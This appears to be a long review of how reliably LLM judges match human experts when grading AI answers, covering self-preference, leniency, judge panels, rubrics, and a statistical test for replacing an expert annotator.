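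Anonymizing the answers and giving the judge a rubric don't help reduce self-preference. Naming the models that wrote the previously anonymous answers reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, and it was still 1.26 places without the rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference in judges that used rubrics, and how predictable the judge found the text didn't fully explain it.

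Much of the self-preference measured in LLM judges may be difficulty recognizing errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. A judge that prefers the substitute as often as it preferred its own answer isn't favoring itself. In reproductions of four well-known studies, this difficulty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

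The results from Ansari and colleagues may have the same explanation. A model trained on a false claim about a drug may repeat the claim in its answer and then accept it as a judge, while other judges mark the answer down. The model would then get too much credit. The physicians' review is still incomplete, so nobody can say yet how many of the extra places were undeserved.

Self-preference also varies by task. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges scored their own model families more leniently. The safest remedy is to use judges from families that aren't being evaluated. If that's impossible, evaluators should report each judge's results separately. Self-preference matters in medicine because OpenAI models showed the two largest effects, and Ansari and colleagues note that medical benchmarks use OpenAI's models as judges more than any others.

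### Leniency toward wrong answers

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLM judges accept wrong answers. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts checked all the feedback from six of the models and marked about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the 14 LLM judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

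At exactly those rates, a judge would agree with the experts 91% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would reach by approving everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

These judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models are much better at recognizing errors. Norman and colleagues report that exact match on JudgeBench rose from 67% for GPT-4o to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But JudgeBench presents answers in pairs, which can hide leniency. A judge that would accept either answer on its own may still pick the better one when it sees both.

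To measure leniency directly, evaluators need plenty of answers they know are wrong. They can make these by taking answers that experts have approved and planting a single error in each, such as a dose multiplied by ten. This takes little expert time, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make.

### Panels of judges and the veto rule

When Jain and colleagues combined their 14 judges by majority vote, they caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most judges accepted most of it. They then tried a minority veto, which rejected a piece of feedback if at least four judges did. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto's estimates of each model's share of valid feedback were within 2.8 percentage points of the experts' figures, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

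These estimates were close partly because errors canceled. Of every 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 are invalid. The veto correctly rejects 23 of these, misses 52, and wrongly rejects 42 valid pieces. The total of 65 rejections is close to 75, but only about a third are correct. Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the 2.8 is probably optimistic.

A stricter veto would have limited benefit because the judges missed many of the same errors. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had missed 80% of it independently, only about 4% (0.8¹⁴) would have escaped all 14. Letting any single judge veto feedback would catch about 74% of the invalid feedback but could also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback.

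Average scores have the same problem. If *n* judges' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*

If 14 judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average score is only about as precise as the average of two independent judges. If all 14 also score half a point too high, their average will be half a point too high.

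Panels work better when the judges have different faults. For example, judges from three companies may each favor their own company's system, and averaging their scores dilutes all three preferences. But *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a small study, found no clear case in which enlarging the panel made verdicts more resistant to bias than a single judge's.

Jain and colleagues got better estimates by correcting for each judge's error rates. Their formula has the same form as the one from Collot and colleagues. The share of a model's feedback that a judge accepts depends on the share that is actually valid and on the judge's two accuracy rates, one for valid and one for invalid feedback. With 14 models and 14 judges, this gives 196 equations and 42 unknowns. A regression finds the values that best fit the equations while staying close to those known from human labels.

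Without human labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points. This was a fairly easy test, because the experts accepted between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback from five of the six models. Guessing the mean of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The correction also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, and the correction can't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong.

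### Scores bunched together

Some judges use only a small part of the scale, either avoiding the extremes or giving almost everything a high score. Recent medical tests found scores bunched at the top. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the weakest model ranked about seventh of eight on average but received 66% of the available points.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five judges score 1,200 responses from two small models that coach dental hygiene students. Two judges gave over 80% of responses full marks for correctness, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave full marks to 29%. One model's average correctness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, but no judge scored the two models more than 0.04 apart, so the published score would have depended far more on the choice of judge than of model.

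Bunched scores can also lower the rank correlation between two judges, because each judge gives many answers the same score. Comparing how often the judge and the experts use each score reveals the bunching. Asking the judge to rank the answers avoids it, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best answer is good enough.

### Missing knowledge and missing sources

An LLM judge often needs a correct reference answer to recognize that a response is wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected expert verdicts on 1,200 model responses to difficult MT-Bench questions and to finance questions, such as how to calculate deferred tax. Without a reference answer, LLM judges agreed well with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges expert-written answers largely fixed the problem.

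Evaluators can therefore also have the judge answer the questions in the validation sample, then compare its agreement with experts on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong. If agreement is much lower on the ones it got wrong, evaluators should give the judge reference answers or not use it on that kind of question.

Even a very capable judge can't check an answer against a document it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system replied that its sources didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the sources, it found that one of them gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

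Kumar and colleagues tested three LLM judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a set of claims with human labels, all three did much better when given the source text. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without it and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of their ability to find errors. A plausible but irrelevant document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Requiring judges to cite a numbered source sentence for each error they reported reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

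Reference answers can also make a judge less precise. They helped on questions with a single correct answer, but when a judge of news summaries already had the source, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the source. A story has many good summaries, and a judge may treat harmless differences from the reference as errors. A medical question about a maximum dose is like the single-answer questions, while advice to a worried patient is more like a summary. For open-ended advice, a list of facts that the answer must contain is probably safer than a complete reference answer.

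Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, tested 81 predictions. Only 32 met the numerical targets they had set beforehand, so their general theory is doubtful. But showing the judges the source greatly helped all three.

### Screening judges without expert labels

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum protocol to follow before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha alongside exact match.
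2. Run each comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that it can't reuse stored responses.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, including one based on preferences and one based on correctness.
5. If repeat reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

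These checks require few resources and are worth doing, although the limit of 0.10 is generous. GPT-5.4 meets it despite changing its verdict on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs. The protocol's most serious omission is a comparison with domain experts, so a judge could pass every step on general benchmarks without judging any medical answers. It also doesn't test for self-preference or separate missed errors from false alarms.

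DeShong and colleagues propose a longer procedure to narrow down the candidate judges before experts spend time on them. Evaluators define the criteria, check the judge's output for missing or constant scores, compare its scores with those of large commercial judges, test for family bias, and check whether using a different judge changes which system they would choose. DeShong and colleagues haven't yet done the sixth and last stage, a comparison with experts.

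Such checks can provide good grounds for rejecting a judge. In the dental study, 35 responses ran to the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or made-up text. Four judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98, almost the same as the 0.99 it gave the others, which a non-expert can recognize as a fault.

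Rejecting a judge because it disagrees with other judges is riskier. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims) in 39% of one model's responses, while the other judges flagged between 4.5% and 20%. Across both models, no other judge agreed with 39 of its flags. Those flags may have been false alarms, or GPT-6.1 Sol may have been the only judge to catch real errors, as the former nurse was among the crowdworkers.

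Passing the checks isn't enough to approve a judge, because judges that accept the same false claim can still agree with one another, give stable scores and show no position bias. A check can also miss a fault because the sample is too small. DeShong and colleagues found no judge that met their criterion for favoring its own model family, but they had only about 200 responses per model, and many scores were near the maximum. They plan to include the 39 unsupported flags in the expert review, which should show whether GPT-6.1 Sol was too strict or the other judges were too lenient.

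## Experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges on the same items

Probes can show that an LLM judge favors long answers or answers from its own model, but they can't show how far its verdicts differ from an expert's. Recent studies had experts and cheaper evaluators label the same items in emotional support, health advice, business plans and student essays. Agreement often varies more between criteria within one field than between fields.

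### Empathy in 200 conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and LLMs on 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each. Each dataset had its own criteria, 21 in all, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice. Three communication experts and three LLMs rated every conversation. The crowd's rating was the average from up to 11 workers, though one dataset had only one worker per conversation.

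The median weighted kappa across the 21 criteria was 0.58 between two experts. It was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the middle of the three experts' ratings, and 0.33 between the crowd and that middle rating. Individual criteria differed a lot:

| Criterion | Two experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
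| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Showing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Staying relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did on 18 of the 21 criteria. The crowd did better on warmth, relevance and fluency, which are probably among the easiest qualities to judge without training. (The study's text gives 0.63 as the crowd's highest kappa, but its table lists 0.70, for warmth.)

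Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 criteria. One supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged more detail or showed understanding.

Training didn't remove the gap. The workers who rated whether supporters explored the person's experiences had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Their kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.76 between two experts.

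Whether the crowd was wrong depends on what evaluators want to measure. For six criteria, the people who had asked for support also rated how the reply made them feel. The median kappa with these ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowd's and the support-seekers' ratings, which would exaggerate their agreement. Still, expert ratings are a poor substitute for asking users whether they feel heard.

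On dismissing emotions, Gemini's kappa with the experts was only 0.17. Strong dismissal may have been uncommon in these 50 conversations, which would lower kappa and make it less precise. But two experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations, so rarity probably doesn't fully explain the low score. A company checking a support chatbot would probably care about this criterion more than most of the others, but it couldn't detect the problem from the median of 0.60.

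The comparison somewhat favors Gemini. Gemini was compared with the median of three ratings, which contains less random error than the single ratings used to measure agreement between experts. Its prompt also included three expert-scored examples for each dataset, while most of the human raters had little or no training. The experts were three of the study's authors, one of whom had trained with another, so independent experts might agree less with each other and with Gemini.

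Matthew Groh, a co-author, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The data support this as a tendency, since Gemini usually agreed more with experts on criteria where experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd). Agreement between two experts was at least 0.58 on ten criteria, and Gemini's agreement with experts was that high on nine of them. But it was also that high on six of the other 11, so low agreement between experts doesn't always mean that a judge will do badly.

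### Health advice in Rwanda

LLM judges did much worse in the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, which compared five LLMs, and juries made up of several LLMs, with local clinicians on 524 question-answer pairs. The best judge matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria, and no judge matched them on demographic bias.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* appears to describe the same clinicians, since the counts and the price match. Six senior doctors with at least three years' experience rated 416 pairs in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Some answers had been machine-translated from the other language, so the doctors were partly rating the translation. This may be one reason they agreed so little with each other (a kappa of 0.32), although the analysis took the translation into account.

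A clinician cost about 75 times as much as the most expensive judge. At those prices, rating all 524 pairs would cost about $4,800 with one clinician and about $63 with the judge. But evaluators who trust the judge on only four criteria would save far less, because a clinician still has to read each question and answer to rate the other seven, and reading probably takes much of the time.

### Choosing the better answer

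Experts and LLM judges agree only moderately on which of two answers to a professional question is better overall. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. An LLM judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. If the two options won about equally often, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.36 and 0.28.

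The study dates from October 2024, and judges have improved greatly since then, but later figures for overall preference are similar. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real work tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and finance. On 220 tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared AI work with a human professional's work without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the professionals. The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement among the professionals themselves.

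The five-point gap looks small partly because of how the study scores ties. Two evaluators get full credit for the same verdict, half credit if only one of them calls a tie, and none for opposite verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The trained grader scored 15.7 points above 50% and the professionals scored 20.8 points above it, so the grader's margin was about three-quarters of theirs. Dividing the raw scores would give 93%.

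The grader's figure also leaves out 12 tasks that the grader often couldn't handle, for example because they required internet access or software it couldn't run. The grader did worse at grading work by OpenAI's stronger models, which may be a form of self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

In 2026, Artiles and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 judge on research reports and found that it agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The tasks and scoring methods differ too much to treat these figures as a trend. But when experts often prefer different answers from one another, a better model can't do much to raise agreement with individual experts.

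### Marking answers against a rubric

LLM judges can do better when someone has already written down what to look for. In one of the clearest successes, Croxford and colleagues had LLMs judge summaries of medical records using a rubric already validated for human evaluators. Their best judge, o3-mini, had a median score difference of zero from the clinicians. Reasoning models generally did better than other models, including models trained for the task.

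OpenAI checked GPT-4.1, its grader for the health conversation benchmark HealthBench, against physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The grader's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the responses and got nearly the same score, 0.707.

On the Japanese version of the benchmark, all nine grader configurations that Hisada and colleagues tested scored higher (0.795 to 0.851) than the physicians (0.756).

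The Japanese result doesn't show that the graders were better than physicians, because the graders' figures measure agreement with the final labels, while the physicians' 0.756 is the share of items on which two physicians agreed before their disagreements were settled. On the other 24.4%, the final label had to match one of the two, so the average physician matched the final labels on about 88% of items (75.6% plus half of 24.4%). The best grader's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% agreement if the two labels are equally common.

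The 88% overstates how well the physicians did, because their own verdicts helped determine the final labels. The fairest test would compare a grader and another physician each with the same physician.

A good result on shared criteria may not apply to a whole benchmark. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries shown with search results, on 41,180 criteria. About 85% of those criteria were each written for a single conversation. The 0.707 was measured only on shared criteria, which made up the other 15%, and on chatbot responses, not search summaries. This check didn't test accuracy on the rest, though it's reasonable to expect it to be similar.

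Rubrics work best when each criterion leaves almost nothing to interpret. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, uses criteria such as whether a calculated value falls within a given tolerance or a required field is present. Its automated grader agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.91), while the human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time.

In *MKA*, the grader disagreed with a human on 3.8% of verdicts, while two humans disagreed with each other on 0.2%, so disagreements were about 19 times as common with the grader. *MKA* describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement, which makes the gap look smaller. When humans are almost unanimous, most of the grader's disagreements are probably errors, and evaluators can examine them one by one to find the cause.

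### Scoring business plans and essays

A written checklist can't include everything that makes a business plan or an essay good. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, such as how to handle a works council (an elected body that represents employees) in a German staffing decision. Two experts then graded each of six models' answers by scoring five general qualities, marking a checklist written for the question, and ranking the answers. The work took more than 4,000 hours.

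The experts often disagreed with each other. On a typical question, two experts put about five of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders (a Kendall's tau of 0.34). DeepSeek v4-Pro, the only LLM judge tested, agreed more closely with individual experts, with a tau of 0.47.

| Model judged | Experts' quality score (1–5) | Judge's quality score | Experts' checklist score | Judge's checklist score |
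|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts did on both measures, but it exaggerated the gaps between them. The best and worst models were 1.10 points apart on the experts' quality score and 1.82 on the judge's. The judge's scores are good enough to rank these models, but publishing them would make the weaker models look considerably worse than the experts thought they were.

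A likely reason the judge agreed with experts better than they agreed with each other is that it follows the models' general quality more consistently than an individual expert does. Arnal and colleagues instead attribute this to the exaggerated scores, but that can't be quite right, because tau depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching the gaps between them doesn't change it.

A judge that never read the answers and always ranked the six models in their overall order would have a tau of about 0.42 with individual experts. This is a rough estimate from the published average ranks, and it assumes that one model's chance of beating another depends only on a fixed strength for each model. The estimate is higher than the experts' 0.34 and not far below DeepSeek's 0.47, so DeepSeek's apparent advantage over the experts is weak evidence that it could tell which answer to a particular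 question was best.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a similar level of disagreement on business cases. Scores from an LLM judge and an expert were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two experts. When the experts reviewed the automated grading afterward, they rated 96% of it as acceptable or mainly acceptable. Experts often accept a score they wouldn't have given, so approval rates can make a judge look much more accurate than independent scoring does.

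A lenient judge can also get a high approval rate from experts. ZDNet Korea describes a study in which three LLMs rated 12 well-regarded units of school science materials from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, and two education experts reviewed the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 2.96, and the experts agreed with 87% of them. Claude Sonnet 4's scores averaged 2.18, and the experts agreed with 37%. With materials this good, a judge that gives almost everything full marks will usually be right, and the study can't show whether that judge would notice a bad lesson.

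In a study reported by Times Higher Education, researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays using four prompts. ChatGPT's average mark was higher than the human marker's in all but one case, and for one essay the difference was 40 marks out of 100. The overall marks were fairly close on average, but the marks on the seven individual criteria differed considerably, so some of the errors canceled out in the total.

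ChatGPT also gave weak essays higher marks than the human did and strong essays lower marks. Some of this effect would appear with any second marker, because an essay that gets an unusually high mark is often one that the first marker happened to like. If two human markers' scores have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.6, essays that the first marks 20 points above average will get marks only about 12 points above average from the second. To find out whether ChatGPT avoids extreme marks, researchers would need to compare the spread of its marks with the spread of human marks.

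### When a judge seems to beat the experts

Some of these judges agreed with expert labels more closely than experts agreed with each other, and others agreed less closely. Much of the difference comes from the kind of expert label used.

| Comparison | Measure | Two experts | Judge and expert label | Expert label used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weighted kappa (median) | 0.58 | 0.60 | Middle of three ratings |
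| Hisada and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.756 | 0.795–0.851 | Final label after review |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% | Individual verdicts |
| *MKA* | Percent agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% | Individual verdicts |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% | Individual scores |
| Arnal and colleagues | Kendall's tau | 0.34 | 0.47 | Individual rankings |

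In both comparisons that used a combined expert label, at least some judges outperformed the experts. In the four that used individual experts' labels, the judge did so only in the European business study, where a fixed ranking would have done nearly as well. Combined labels are usually the better reference for finding a judge's errors. But to test whether a judge is as good as an expert, evaluators should compare both with the same kind of label.

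### Which criteria judges handle well

LLM judges did best on features that a reader can point to in the text. In the empathy study, Gemini's kappas were highest for encouraging the person to say more (0.86) and exploring their experiences (0.76), both of which usually involve asking questions. Experts also tend to agree on such features. In the European business study, the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for general quality.

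Results were less consistent on criteria that required inferring what someone meant or felt. Gemini did badly on "dismissing emotions" but reached 0.59 on "demonstrating understanding", where two experts reached 0.43. Gemini may have done better on the second criterion because it asked about paraphrasing, which is visible in the text. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on each criterion rather than assume it will fail on every one that sounds subjective.

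Evaluators can often replace a vague criterion with criteria that can be checked in the text, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk instead of whether it is safe. This makes agreement easier, but the narrower criteria may leave out part of what experts care about, so an answer can meet all of them and still be bad advice. In the business study, even when the same expert marked the checklist and ranked the answers, the checklist ranking and the direct ranking had a tau of only 0.67, which means that two or three of the 15 pairs of models were reversed on a typical question.

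A judge can miss every example of a rare fault and still have high overall agreement with experts. If 2% of answers showed demographic bias, evaluators would need about 1,500 random answers to find 30 examples. It usually takes less work to collect or write examples of the fault and test the judge on those separately.

A judge's lack of local knowledge can matter less if experts put that knowledge in the rubric. A judge doesn't need to know Japan's emergency number if the criterion states it, and the Japanese graders did reasonably well with criteria that local physicians had approved. But the Rwandan judges had to decide for themselves whether an answer could be biased against a local group. Experts can write down phone numbers, approved drugs and referral rules, but they can't list every way an answer might be unfair or unsuitable.

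*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) used LLM judges to assess whether AI replies sounded authentic in eating-disorder support groups and Russian-language forums that document conflict. Experts first rated 200 examples, and the judges' combined rankings correlated strongly with theirs. This supports using the judges to compare the average results of different training methods, but it is much weaker evidence that they would detect a single reply that could harm someone in one of those groups.

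Crowdworkers only partly fit this pattern. They did well on warmth and relevance but poorly on practical advice, even though practical advice should be easy to see in the text. Few recent comparisons include crowdworkers, so it's hard to say whether the empathy results would hold in medicine or business.

### What newer models may have changed

Several of these judges are now old. The empathy study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Croxford and colleagues' best judge was o3-mini. Newer models know more and make fewer reasoning errors, so agreement has probably improved where it was low because the judge lacked knowledge, which may partly explain the low agreement with dietitians in 2024. Gemini's 0.17 on dismissing emotions may also be out of date, but evaluators should rerun that test before relying on a current judge to assess this.

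More capable models don't always agree more closely with experts, however. In the Japanese study, which used late-2026 models, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, scored highest, with 0.851 when its reasoning was off and 0.820 to 0.825 when it was on. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a much larger commercial model, came last at 0.795. The differences among the top few are too small to matter, but GPT-6.1 Sol's lower score probably isn't due to chance. Its case scores were also the furthest from the physicians', differing by an average of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.14 for Qwen.

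Evaluators choosing a judge should therefore test several against their own expert labels, including smaller models and versions with reasoning switched off. The most powerful model may not agree best with their experts.

The systems being judged are also improving. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most, both with each other and with the grader, on work by the weaker models, because it was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As AI work approaches professional standard, judges have to detect smaller faults. A current judge may therefore be much better than the 2024 judges at evaluating 2024 answers, yet agree with experts no more often on answers from current systems.

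## Testing whether an LLM judge can replace an expert

Whether 80% agreement is good enough for an LLM judge depends on how often people agree with one another on the same task. Physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts in the Japanese health study, while the human raters in *MKA* agreed on 99.8%.

It makes more sense to test whether an LLM judge does about as well as another expert would than to test whether its agreement with experts is above some threshold. Hiring another expert is usually the alternative to using the judge, and nobody has a general rule for setting the threshold.

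### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. At least three experts and the LLM label the same random sample of items. The evaluators then follow these steps:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, check whether the LLM or the left-out expert is closer to the remaining experts. With categories, the closer one matches more of their labels. With ratings, the closer one has the smaller typical distance from their scores. Many items are ties.
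3. Take the share of items on which only the left-out expert is closer, and subtract the share on which only the LLM is closer. Test whether this difference, *d*, is below a margin, *ε*.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct the results for having run several tests.
5. Count the experts against whom the LLM passed. If they make up at least half, the LLM can replace an expert.

The test in step 3 is a t-test on *n* items:

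*t* = (*d* − *ε*) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the item results, which are 1 if the expert is closer, −1 if the LLM is closer, and 0 for a tie. This is a non-inferiority test, so a clearly negative *t* means that the LLM is not worse than the expert by more than the margin. Calderon and colleagues call this a win for the LLM, although the expert may have been closer on more items.

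The correction is necessary because each extra test is another chance for the LLM to pass by luck. The tests also overlap, since each expert is part of the reference for the others. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for this overlap. With three experts, a single win requires the smallest of the three *p*-values to be below 0.009, two wins require the two smallest to be below 0.018, and three wins require all three to be below 0.027.

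Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 items and find that 50 to 100 are usually enough. The procedure also works with two experts, but each is then compared with only one other person, so there is no consensus to measure against.

### An example with 100 answers

Suppose three physicians and an LLM judge label 100 answers as safe or harmful, and the evaluators leave out the first physician. The judge is closer to the other two physicians on 15 answers, the first physician is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The difference *d* is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, and *s* is 0.59, so the standard error is 0.059.

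Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people being replaced are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The same data give different answers:

| Margin | *t* | *p* | Result if all three physicians give these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.53 | 0.006 | The judge passes |
| 0.15 | −1.69 | 0.047 | The judge fails after correction |
| 0.10 | −0.84 | 0.20 | The judge fails |

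The choice of margin therefore decides the outcome, and evaluators have to make it before they see the labels.

To compare several judges, Calderon and colleagues use the average advantage probability, which is the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the left-out expert, averaged over the experts. In the example it is 80% for the LLM and 85% for the physician. Ties count in favor of whichever is being scored, which raises both figures. The measure is useful for ranking judges on one dataset but is easy to misread on its own.

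### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten existing datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With no examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. No model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, in which experts rated summaries of news articles.

Calderon and colleagues class the labelers as experts in only three of the ten datasets, including MT-Bench and SummEval. At least one model passed on all seven of the others, which were labeled by crowdworkers or trained workers, even though the margin was narrower there. Three datasets are too few to prove that experts are harder to replace, but the results are consistent with that.

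A model can also fail the test because items have too few labels. MT-Bench items had only about two labels on average, so most comparisons relied on one other person's opinion. On SummEval, the models failed mainly because they used the rating scale differently from the experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed once the prompt included four scored examples.

These results come from models that are now old. In a November 2026 rerun with newer models and each model's best prompt, six of 11 models passed the same test on SummEval with a margin of only 0.1. One of the six was a small Llama 3.1 model from the same family as one that had failed in 2025, so better prompts and a different selection of items probably explain part of the change.

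### How wide the margin should be

For yes-or-no labels from three experts, the margin *d* equals the left-out expert's rate of agreement with the other two minus the judge's rate of agreement with them. This is because an answer counts for the judge or the left-out expert only when those two disagree and the remaining two experts agree with each other.

With a margin of 0.2, a judge can therefore pass even if it agrees with experts almost 20 percentage points less often than they agree with one another. If physicians agree with one another on 75.6% of answers, a judge that agrees with them on 56% will pass, given a large enough sample. Guessing would agree with them on 50% if the two labels were equally common.

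Calderon and colleagues give two reasons for allowing an LLM the widest margin when it is compared with experts. The main one is that experts are expensive and hard to find, so replacing them saves more, and evaluators can accept a larger loss in quality in return. The other is that experts are more reliable than crowdworkers and so set a harder standard. Careless crowdworkers are easier to match, so a narrower margin helps keep a weak model from passing against them.

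Some margin is necessary, because a judge exactly as good as an expert would almost never pass with a margin of zero. The suggested values fall in the range where the test separates models from one another. Below 0.05 nearly every model in the study failed on nearly every dataset, and above 0.3 nearly every model passed. But a value in that range can still be too lenient for a hospital.

The cost argument is reasonable when evaluators want an average. If the judge's extra errors are random, labeling 10,000 answers instead of 200 can more than make up for them. The argument is much weaker when people act on individual labels, because the evaluator saves the physician's fee but the error harms the patient who receives a bad answer. In drug trials, researchers base the non-inferiority margin on how much benefit patients could acceptably lose, and a lower price doesn't justify a wider margin.

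Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes as a consideration, accept any margin that researchers can justify, and suggest requiring more wins in high-stakes fields. For medical or legal uses, it seems best to base the margin on the harm mistakes could cause and treat 0.2 as far too wide unless someone can defend it. A narrower margin requires more expert labels. With 65% ties, a judge exactly as good as one expert needs about 55 items for an 80% chance of passing against that expert at a margin of 0.2. It needs about 220 at 0.1 and 870 at 0.05, before any correction for multiple tests.

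### Why a judge that flags nothing can pass

Suppose the three physicians agree on all 100 answers, 10 of which are harmful, and the judge labels every answer safe. Each physician is closer than the judge on the 10 harmful answers and ties with it on the other 90. With a margin of 0.2, *t* is −3.3 against every physician, so the judge passes despite missing all 10 harmful answers.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and something close to it happened in their data. On SummEval's consistency criterion, which is whether a summary's claims match the article, the experts gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, gave it 97% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts' scores, yet it won against all three experts. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but it won against none of the experts because it gave the top score to only about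 a third of the summaries.

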